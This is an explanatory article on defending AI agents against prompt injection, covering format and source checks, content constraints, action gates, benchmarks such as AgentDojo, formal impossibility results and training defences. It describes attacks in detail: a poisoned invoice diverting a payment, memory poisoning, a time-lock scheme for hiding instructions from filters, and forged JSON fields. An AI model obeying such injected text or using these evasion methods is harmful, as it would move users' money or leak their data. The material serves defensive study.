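# Securing the control channels of AI agents against injected instructions

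## Control messages and the checks that can be put on them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a bank's payment system, that it uses to carry out tasks. People, and increasingly other programs, give agents these tasks in ordinary language, so anyone who can place text where an agent will read it has some chance of steering the agent. A control message is a message meant to change what an agent does, and a control channel is any path by which such a message reaches the agent. Engineers can verify that a control message has the right form and comes from the right sender, as they have long done for other software. It is still an open question whether these checks are enough for agents, or whether designers must also limit what a message may say and what the agent may do with it.

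### What reaches the model

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks the loop into steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database and write out its reasoning. The model then generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the text the model sees, and the loop starts again. Since the model produces only text and the harness turns that text into emails and payments, a developer can put a check in the harness that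 does not depend on the model.

The context window is the text a model can use when producing its next output. Halfway through a task, it holds the system prompt, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the model's earlier reasoning and the tool results so far. A conventional program would take these in through separate inputs, but a language model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Short markers label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its label.

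Several kinds of text in that sequence have a legitimate claim to direct the agent:

- the developer's system prompt, which sets standing rules;
- the user's request;
- a task from another agent, in systems where one model sets goals for others;
- a tool description, which tells the model what a tool does and when to use it;
- an approval, by which a person or program permits a pending action;
- stored memory and configuration files, which carry instructions over from earlier work.

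Web pages, incoming emails and most other tool results are data, and problems arise when a model treats them as control messages. The distinction between the two is not always clear. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The user wants a stranger's text to cause an action, so a rule that data may never influence actions would forbid the task.

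### Prompt injection and its ancestors

Prompt injection is an attack in which an attacker's text makes a language model act as if the text were an instruction from someone entitled to give it. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system as its user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) describes recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a 2026 industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes two further routes. An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory, which affects later tasks, or compromise a tool whose output goes straight into the model's context.

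Older systems had the same weakness. In the 1960s AT&T's telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, which CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, calls in-band signalling. Callers could phone for free by playing a 2,600 hertz tone into a pay phone, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone. According to Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this class of attack remained possible until Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved the commands to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues use the same precedent only as an analogy and make no claim about why engineers designed the new system.

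SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, is closer to the present case. Programs use SQL to query databases. A vulnerable web application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL, which the database then parses as a whole. If the input contains characters that end the intended value and begin a new command, the database executes that command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application first sends the query with placeholders for the values, and the database fixes the query's structure. The application then supplies the values, which the database compares or stores but never parses as commands. The application doesn't need to recognise malicious input, because no value can alter the structure.

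The cure for SQL injection relies on a grammar, which lets a parser determine which positions in a query hold commands and which hold values. English has no such positions. "The account number has changed" is a report in one letter and, in effect, an instruction in another, and a model that has learned to follow instructions will follow them wherever they appear. A developer can put an invoice in a field labelled "data", but the model still processes the field as language. David C attributes the difficulty to how a language model works, since it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He concludes that a complete cure may never come. Schneier adds that mixing instructions with data is part of what makes these models useful, because users want data to change what the models do. He nevertheless expects that somebody will one day separate the two. The argument applies to language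 models as engineers now build them and does not prove that separation is impossible.

### Four places to intervene

A designer who cannot separate instructions from data inside the model can still put checks around it. A format check tests whether a message has the required structure, fields and types. A source check tests whether the message comes unaltered from its stated sender, usually with a cryptographic signature. A content constraint limits the statements and requests a message can contain. It may use a closed vocabulary, a comparison with a trusted record, or a judgement of meaning, often made by a second model. An action gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call according to a policy.

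An invented example shows how these differ. A company runs two agents. The orchestrator reads incoming invoices and sends payment orders to the payments agent, which operates the bank's payment tool. An attacker emails an invoice that imitates one from a real supplier and says the supplier has changed banks. The orchestrator accepts this and writes an order for 4,800 euros with the supplier's name and the attacker's account number, then signs and sends it.

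The order passes the format check because every field is present, the amount is positive and the account number is the right length. It also passes the source check, because the orchestrator did write it and nobody altered it on the way. The signature would have exposed an outsider posing as the orchestrator, but it cannot show that the orchestrator based the order on false information. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class the earlier outputs of other agents as untrusted in their threat model, along with web pages and email.

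A content constraint can stop the payment if it checks the order against the right fact. For example, the payments agent could compare the account number with a supplier register that the invoice cannot change, and reject the order because the numbers differ. A closed vocabulary would go further. If an order could name only a supplier from a fixed list, and the payments agent looked up the account itself, the orchestrator could not send the attacker's number. A second model that judges whether the order looks reasonable is less reliable, because a routine payment to a known supplier does look reasonable. If that model also reads the invoice, the same text may mislead it too.

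The action gate sits at the bank tool. A policy that only caps payments at 5,000 euros lets the payment through, but one that also requires a person to approve payments to any new account holds it until then. This rule resembles the comparison with the register, but the content constraint checks the order before the payments agent acts on it, while the gate checks the agent's tool call, whatever prompted it. The table shows the result of each check working alone on the poisoned invoice and four invented variants.

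| Event | Format check | Source check | Content constraint: account must match the register | Action gate: cap of 5,000 euros, approval for new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order, induced by the poisoned invoice, to pay the attacker's account | Passes | Passes | Stops it | Holds it |
| An outsider sends a similar order in the orchestrator's name | Passes | Stops it | Stops it | Holds it |
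| Signed order with the right account, plus an extra field of text telling the payments agent to pay another | Stops it | Passes | Passes | Holds any payment to the new account |
| Signed order to pay the real merchant 4,900 euros for a bill of 490 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Text in a bank statement hijacks the payments agent itself | No order to check | No order to check | No order to check | Holds any payment to a new account |

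The overpayment passes every check because neither the register nor the gate's policy contains the price of the paper. Comparing the payment with the original purchase order would stop it. Human approval can also fail, because a person who sees only the merchant's name and a plausible amount will probably approve. The approval then becomes another control message based on false information.

### Borrowed authority

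The attacker in the example cannot move the company's money himself, so he gets the agents to do it for him. Norm Hardy named this failure the confused deputy in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on his behalf. A signature does not solve this problem, because it only authenticates the sender. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access. The payments agent has authenticated the orchestrator, but nobody entitled to authorise a payment to that account has done so.

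Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. In the example, the orchestrator needs to read the supplier register but not edit it. If it could edit the register, the poisoned invoice might induce it to change the merchant's account first, and the payment would then pass the comparison that had stopped it. Action gates such as Progent apply the principle to each tool call.

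David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting the damage. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. An orchestrator that has just read a stranger's invoice could then do no more than the stranger could, which might be to submit the invoice for review. That would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of the reason for automating the work. It is therefore as important to measure how much a defence reduces a system's usefulness as how many attacks it stops.

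### Measuring attacks and defences

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Even a low rate can be serious. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Many published rates come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office in which researchers can attack agents without harming anyone. It has four environments: a workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has legitimate user tasks, 97 in all, and a smaller set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks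 and 9 goals make 144 cases, and the four environments have 629 in total. In each case, the agent works on the user's task and comes across the attacker's text where a third party could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

Fixed code then inspects the state of the environment to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the outcome because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate. The first figure helps in interpreting the third, because a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence. In their 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier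 to attack, partly because weak models often accepted the injected task but failed to carry it out.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a poor attack. Against GPT-4o, then a leading model, one generic injection succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases. When the same message addressed the user by the wrong name, the rate fell to 23.2 per cent, with no change in the agent or its defences. This is why it matters whether a test is static or adaptive. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack against it. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried repeats the user's request after every tool result. They judged it reasonable against their own attack but unlikely to withstand an attacker who knew about it, since the injected text could include an instruction to disregard any later instructions.

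AgentDojo's developers intended it as a framework to which others would add new attacks, but much of the later work has used it as a static benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues object that the headline results for action gates and related designs rest mostly on its fixed set of injections. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and they work for a company that builds agent-security tools. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected used automated search to improve the attack, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. They also object that existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, favour tasks that the user's prompt fully specifies. A defence that keeps everything the agent reads from influencing its actions reduces performance little on such tasks, but would reduce it far more on tasks where the agent has to act on what it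 finds.

AgentDojo remains in wide use, but it has changed since 2024. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) reported runs of 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four suites. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, compared with the original 629. A version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds a terminal environment and attacks aimed at mass data theft. Two attack success rates reported "on AgentDojo" may therefore come from different sets of cases.

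## What formal arguments show about filtering and security

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo test a defence against attacks that people have already devised. A proof can show that a defence stops every attack of a given kind, or that no defence of a given kind is sufficient, but only for the agent and attacker that its assumptions describe. Some researchers have proved that certain types of filter cannot catch every attack. Others have tried to define what makes an agent secure and to prove which defences meet that definition.

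### Forbidden meanings

A filter that judges meaning has to work out what a text would do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no program can do this reliably for every text. Their attacker is a user who wants forbidden material out of a chatbot, while the attacker in indirect prompt injection is an outsider who wants an agent to act, but both need to get text past a filter.

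The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation ends. To predict the deletion, a filter must predict whether the calculation ends, and no algorithm can do that for all calculations. Language models accept programs as input and follow instructions that amount to programs, so a filter that judges the models' behaviour faces the same problem.

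The theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede this but cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard when memory is finite. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks all harmful code by rejecting every message containing code, though such a filter would reject much harmless code too.

Another argument in the same paper applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that the user may know how to reverse it. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, because the user can recover it. For any permitted string and any forbidden one, some cipher turns the forbidden string into the permitted one. A filter that checks only the output cannot rule out that the user will decode it, so it would have to forbid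 the permitted string too. The filter must therefore permit all strings or none.

The argument is weakest where it requires the filter to exclude every possible decoding. A practical filter can pass a weather report because hardly anyone uses weather reports as ciphertext. The result also covers only outputs, and only those the recipient can decode. An attacker can decode an email he receives, but a bank's payment tool that receives an encrypted account number will return an error.

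Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, which let a user obtain forbidden material in harmless parts. For example, ransomware consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them himself. The forbidden text is *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each *e* is a permitted part and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that checks one part at a time has no access to *S* or the other parts. But the user must already know *S*, and the parts must give him something he lacks. Single letters would not help him, since he would need to know the forbidden text to put them in order.

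Action gates can have the same weakness. If a gate caps each payment at 5,000 euros but checks each call separately, an attacker can order ten payments of 4,900 euros. A gate that keeps a running total would prevent this. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend borrowing from conventional security, above all access control. They also consider the strictest form of a closed vocabulary, in which the provider approves every permitted input and output in advance, but this would reduce the model to a large lookup table.

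### Messages that take too long to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on input filters from the difference in computing power between the filter and the model. The argument assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that the filter can query the model during training but lacks full access to the model's internals in use, and that the filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.

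Their construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a long, fixed amount of computation. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the sender multiplies two large primes *p* and *q* to get *n* and picks a number *r*. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

Anyone without the primes must, as far as cryptographers know, square *r* *t* times in succession, and extra processors do not help. The sender knows the primes, so he can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and compute *s* in a few steps. The attack then runs as follows:

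1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Until somebody solves the puzzle, the whole package looks like random bits.
2. Language models write by picking each token at random from calculated probabilities. The attacker has a small model write an innocent prompt but feeds it the package in place of random bits, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. The target model works back from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.
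4. A filter with much less computing time cannot tell the package from random bits, and so cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues prove that any model *M* has a modified version *M*′ that has this weakness but almost always behaves exactly like *M* on innocent prompts. Ordinary testing would therefore be unlikely to reveal the change.

The theorem requires a target model that looks for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when attackers stole over 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorem refutes the claim that a fast external filter could protect every possible model, but it does not show that any model on sale has this weakness or that filters miss the attacks people actually write.

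The gap in ability between filter and model matters even without cryptography, because a small filter may fail to read an obscure language or code that a large model reads easily. A filter as capable as the model would close that gap, but Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had and trusted such a filter could use it instead of the model. Their objection is less persuasive for agents, because a strong filter without access to tools would be a less valuable target than the agent, though it would be expensive to run.

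Ball and colleagues prove stronger results under other assumptions. Even a filter with more computing power than the model fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, but the model must then be cooperating with the attacker. Output filters can also fail when the harm in an output is itself hard to compute. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A payment to an account outside the supplier register is easy to recognise, so an action gate can block it without detecting the attack that caused it. Their general conclusion that external filters cannot make a model safe does not extend to such a gate.

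*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines whether a model can recover from its internal representations which text came from a trusted source. For two equally likely sources, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 1 if the sources never produce the same internal representation and 0 if their representations are identically distributed. Any overlap therefore rules out perfect prevention, even if the error rate is only one in a billion. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives an impossibility proof for programs that rewrite prompts continuously, without sudden jumps, and leave safe prompts unchanged. The proof does not apply to classifiers that may reject a prompt.

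### What a secure agent would be

Security against prompt injection is harder to define than it looks. Suppose Alice has an assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone by sending her calendar. An attacker emails it an injected instruction to send the calendar, and it obeys. Under the simplest definition, a secure agent never obeys injected text, so this is a failure, even though the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Under noninterference, a classical definition from 1982, nothing the attacker sees may depend on Alice's private data, so the assistant would be insecure even when it answers meeting requests as she intended.

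*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that cannot be hijacked. Both run under the same action gate and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. The only difference is that the real agent's model may obey injected instructions, while the reference agent's model never does. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attack lets the attacker distinguish two possible values of the private data, some message to the reference agent would also have let the attacker distinguish them.

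In symbols, let *O* be the real agent with its gate and *V* the reference agent with the same gate. For each completed run *x*, let Sec(*x*) be the secrets that the agent reads, Act(*x*) the attacker's inputs and Obs(*x*) what the attacker observes. Two runs *x*₁ and *x*₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) when the attacker does the same in both but sees something different:

leak(*x*₁, *x*₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇔ Sec(*x*₁) = σ₁ ∧ Sec(*x*₂) = σ₂ ∧ Act(*x*₁) = Act(*x*₂) ∧ Obs(*x*₁) ≠ Obs(*x*₂).

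*O* is relatively secure with respect to *V* if

∀ *x*₁, *x*₂ ∈ Runs(*O*), ∀ σ₁, σ₂: leak(*x*₁, *x*₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ ∃ *y*₁, *y*₂ ∈ Runs(*V*): leak(*y*₁, *y*₂, σ₁, σ₂),

where *y*₁ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as *x*₁, and *y*₂ with the same as *x*₂. The attacker's inputs may differ between the *x* runs and the *y* runs. Alice's assistant passes for this reason, because a genuine meeting request to the reference agent reveals the same difference between two calendars. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it add the code to its reply, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

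This freedom to choose another input also makes the definition lenient. For example, a plan might read a guess from the attacker and tell him whether it matches a four-digit PIN, and an injection might make the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, the attacker can tell them apart using the reference agent by guessing one of them. The injected disclosure therefore counts as secure, even though it reveals the whole PIN and an honest run answers only one guess. Dongol therefore adds a stricter version, uniform relative security, which the PIN example fails. It requires a fixed rule that translates the attacker's inputs into inputs for the reference agent without depending on the secrets.

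### Which defences meet the definition

The main positive result concerns a fence, a gate that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that if the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call, and never gives any of them back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The gate silently refuses each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown him. The paper applies the definition to 25 small example agents, including these:

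| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The plan blocks sending before it reads the email | Secure |
| The plan blocks sending just after it reads the email | Leaks, because the injected call can come first |
| The gate allows one message, and the plan sends it before reading the email | Secure against injected sends |
| The gate allows one message, and the plan reads the email first | Leaks, because the injected call can use up the allowance |
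| The user approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks, because the injected message can use the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker cannot see timing; otherwise leaks |
| The agent marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model is assumed to respect the marks |
| A model without tools reads the email and drafts a reply, which the plan sends | Leaks, because the draft can quote private notes |
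| The same, but the gate refuses any message derived from private notes | Secure if refusals are invisible, but the honest reply is refused too |

Approving an exact message leaks information through timing. Suppose the injection tells the agent to send a private value. The gate lets the value through only if it equals the reply that Alice approved, in which case the attacker receives that reply one step early. He learns from the timing whether the two are equal.

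Labels on private data can also fail to prevent a leak. In one example, an agent tracks private data with labels like those of CaMeL, an architecture that keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans tool calls. Following its plan, the agent asks a second model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. The gate allows either digit because both are public, but an injection can make the answer depend on Alice's private notes, which reveals one bit of information about them.

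An agent can meet the definition of security without being useful. A gate that refuses every call meets it, because the reference agent runs under the same gate and loses the same abilities. Dongol models a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which an outsider's comment on a public project led an agent to publish private data in a proposed code change. A fence that withdrew the tool for proposing changes would prevent this leak, but it would also stop an agent whose user had asked it to fix the reported problem.

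### What the proofs assume

Dongol makes pessimistic assumptions about the model's obedience. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, and an injected call can carry anything in the agent's memory. Its other assumptions favour the defender. The fence theorem covers only injections that make one tool call each. It also assumes that the attacker chooses before the run when the model will obey, so obedience cannot depend on a secret or on the gate's last response. Every tool call and read must go through the gate, and refusals must have no effect that the attacker can see.

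The definition also covers only leaks. It excludes the poisoned invoice that diverted a payment to an attacker's account, because the attacker learned no secret. It also excludes systems of several agents, and agents that choose each call after seeing the last result, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The version without timing misses some leaks as well. Dongol compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads, so an injection that sends a message for one secret and none for another does not count as a leak, although a real recipient would notice the difference.

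Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of these results in about 31,600 lines. An error in the reasoning is therefore unlikely, but the check cannot show that a deployed agent satisfies the assumptions. An attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, reported in 2024, shows how an assumption can fail. A web page induced ChatGPT to store an instruction, which then loaded into every later conversation and made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of this attack, a fence that restores the tools for each new conversation leaks, because the stored instruction is loaded again with the memory. The proof applies again only if the gate treats the memory as untrusted.

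The proofs also don't give attack success rates. Marking untrusted text counts as a leak in Dongol's table because the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marks. The result would be the same whether real models ignored them once in ten attempts or once in a million, and only experiments on real models can measure that rate.

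## Experiments on format checks: delimiters, schemas and role markers

Developers mark untrusted text because models treat marked text as data much of the time in practice, though no proof guarantees that they will. Developers put symbols around a web page, reserve special tokens for the boundary between instructions and data, or train the model to prioritize text by its sender. Software that passes messages between agents also uses schemas, which fix each message's fields and their types.

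How well delimiters, schemas and role markers work depends on what reads them. A parser applies fixed rules and finds the same structure every time. A language model has learned from examples what a boundary usually looks like, so it can miss a real boundary or detect one where there is none.

### Marking untrusted text

A delimiter is a character or string that marks where one piece of text ends and another begins. A developer can put a web page between two rows of symbols and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. Willison showed in 2023 that an attacker could bypass this defense without using the symbols, by writing text that looked like the finished answer and then adding a new request.

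Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft made the marks harder to escape in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). One version of spotlighting puts delimiters around the untrusted text. Another inserts a special character between all its words, so that an attacker cannot close the marked region and write outside it. A third encodes the whole text, for example in Base64. In each version, the developer explains the marking in the system prompt and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Encoding separates untrusted text from the developer's instructions most clearly, but a weaker model may be unable to decode the text.

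Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on OpenAI's GPT models from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. This was a static test, and the method still relies on the model to follow the system prompt. Spotlighting is easy to add because it needs no training, and researchers still use it as a baseline. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the defences it compares with its own.

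### Reserved tokens and trained priorities

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, takes its idea from the parameterised query. The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, which is an ordinary program. The front end joins them with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens, so an attacker cannot insert a real boundary. The developers also fine-tune the model on examples where the data sometimes contains an instruction and the correct answer always ignores it.

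The comparison with SQL holds only for the front end, which guarantees where the reserved tokens appear, much as a database guarantees the structure of a query. But the model learns from examples how to treat the text after a token, so it may mishandle an unfamiliar attack.

SecAlign, also from 2024, changes the training. StruQ shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign pairs it with the wrong one. For a prompt *x* that contains an injection, let *y*⁺ be the answer to the user's request and *y*⁻ the answer to the injected request. Training minimises

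−log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a positive constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely than they were at the start. This is preference training, which developers otherwise use to make models helpful and polite. In 2025 Meta released openly available models trained in this way.

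Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI generalised the boundary between instructions and data into a ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), with the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above the text that tools return. The model learns to follow lower-ranked requests that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen those that conflict. A passage's rank depends on its role marker, the label that names its source. This is a weak point if models rely more on style than on labels, as Ye and colleagues found.

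By 2026 such training had become part of commercial models. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo's tasks on an agent built on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already trained to resist injection. With no further defence, 0.2 per cent of 935 ready-made instruction injections succeeded, compared with 45.8 per cent for the generic injection against GPT-4o in 2024. The two tests used different attacks and formatted tool results differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training. The injections were also old and public, and attackers who adapt to trained defences succeed much more often.

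### How well models separate instructions from data

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues looked for a measure that depends less on the attacker's skill than an attack success rate does. They take a harmless request, which they call a probe, and put it once among the instructions and once in the data. A model that separates the two should carry out the request in the first position and treat it as mere text in the second. In symbols, let *g*(*s*, *d*) be the model's output for instruction *s* and data *d*, and let *x* be the probe. The separation score is the average of

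*D*( *g*(*s*, *d* + *x*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ),

where *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are. If the model ignores the difference in position, the outputs match and the score is zero.

Outside users usually cannot see a model's full output probabilities, so the practical version checks for a telltale word in the output. Suppose the instruction is to summarise an article about bridges, and the probe asks for the capital of France. "Paris" is unlikely to appear in the answer unless the model has followed the probe. The researchers take only the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, then calculate the share of these where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. Excluding the other cases prevents a model from scoring well because it could not answer the probe in either position.

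None of the tested models reached a high separation score. Rewording the prompts and training the models further either did little to improve separation or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. Many users would also be happy to see a harmless question about France answered, so a low score does not mean that a model would obey an instruction to send money to a stranger. The low scores do show that the models mixed up instructions and data even when nobody was trying to confuse them.

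### What a schema accepts

Programs can check a message against its schema before any model reads it. Validation code rejects a message that lacks a required field, has an unexpected field or contains text where a number belongs.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps and passes a shared record between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this record typed state and treats its schema as a contract between the steps. It recommends strict validation because a step that writes an undeclared field can cause an error that appears much later and elsewhere. Developers typically declare the schema as a TypedDict or a Pydantic model, but only Pydantic checks the values at runtime.

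Neither limits the content of a string, the type used for text. Suppose a payment order has a note field. "Deliver to the rear entrance" is a string, and so is a sentence telling the payments agent that the supplier has changed banks, so validation accepts both. A developer can restrict the field to a certain length or pattern, or to a fixed list of notes. A fixed list prevents attackers from writing their own text in the field, but the schema then constrains content as well as format, and it rejects every legitimate note that nobody foresaw.

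The danger depends on where the string goes next. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) examined the code of LangGraph 1.2.8 and found that the types cover the graph's state, input and output, while the model-facing loop still receives messages and returns tool calls. The types therefore constrain the developer's code. Once a step copies the string into a prompt, the model reads it as language, like everything else in its context window.

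*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) catalogues 193 threats, including instructions placed in LangGraph's state fields and instructions in data fields that pass schema validation. The paper also describes how a well-formed message can lose information that the receiver needs to judge it. For example, one agent records an amount of 500 and its source, the user, but the next agent receives only the number, which is valid but has no known origin. Generative AI produced the first draft of the catalogue's entries. The catalogue contains no experiments, so it explains how such attacks could work but not how often they would.

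### Forged facts in a valid record

Choi and colleagues studied an attack they call agent data injection, in which the message is valid and contains no instruction to ignore the user. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for a fact supplied by the system, such as the sender of an email, the number of a button on a web page or the record of a check that the agent has run. The agent then continues the user's task using false information.

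The study divides what an agent reads into trusted data, which comes from the tool or the agent itself, and untrusted data, which is anything an attacker can control. The same record can contain both. When an email tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the identifier and sender, and the tool supplies the field names, so these are trusted. The subject and body are untrusted because the email's writer chose them. The attacker can write untrusted data and knows the format in which the agent receives it, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the tools or the services behind them.

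Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, and let *U* ‖ *A* mean that the attacker's text is embedded in the untrusted data. An ordinary instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, (*T*, *U*)).

The model then produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

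LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* ‖ *A*, *U*)),

so that the output is almost what it would have been if the text had stood among the trusted data. The left side is the same in both formulas, because the attacker can write only into untrusted fields.

The first formula describes the failure that Zverev and colleagues measure. A model could achieve a perfect separation score and still fail in the way the second formula describes, because they move their probe between instructions and data but never from one part of the data to another. StruQ and the instruction hierarchy have the same gap. They teach a model to tell instructions from data, but Choi and colleagues point out that this does not protect a trusted field from an untrusted one.

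The attack works through delimiters. In JSON, a common text format for tool results, braces enclose a record and double quotation marks enclose the names and values in it. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. The parser always treats an escaped mark as an ordinary character that is part of the body. Correct escaping also stops SQL injection, which needs a delimiter that the parser accepts.

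A model has no fixed rule for where a field starts, so it may mistake an escaped quotation mark followed by a field name for the start of a new field. An attacker can therefore write the outline of a second email inside the body of the first, with a colleague's address as its sender, and the model may read two emails where the parser reads one. Choi and colleagues call this technique probabilistic delimiter injection.

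### How often models accept the forgery

To measure this, the researchers gave six models seven kinds of tool results. Six kinds were in JSON, including emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments. The seventh was a text summary of a web page, like those that browsing agents produce. The 157 test cases asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

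Attacks on JSON succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and attacks on web pages in 33.3 to 100 per cent. Without an attack, the models answered over 80 per cent of the JSON questions and nearly all the web questions correctly, so confusion about the tasks does not explain the results. Part of the difference between the formats arises because the browsing agents do not escape the characters that mark a page element, so the attacker can use the real ones.

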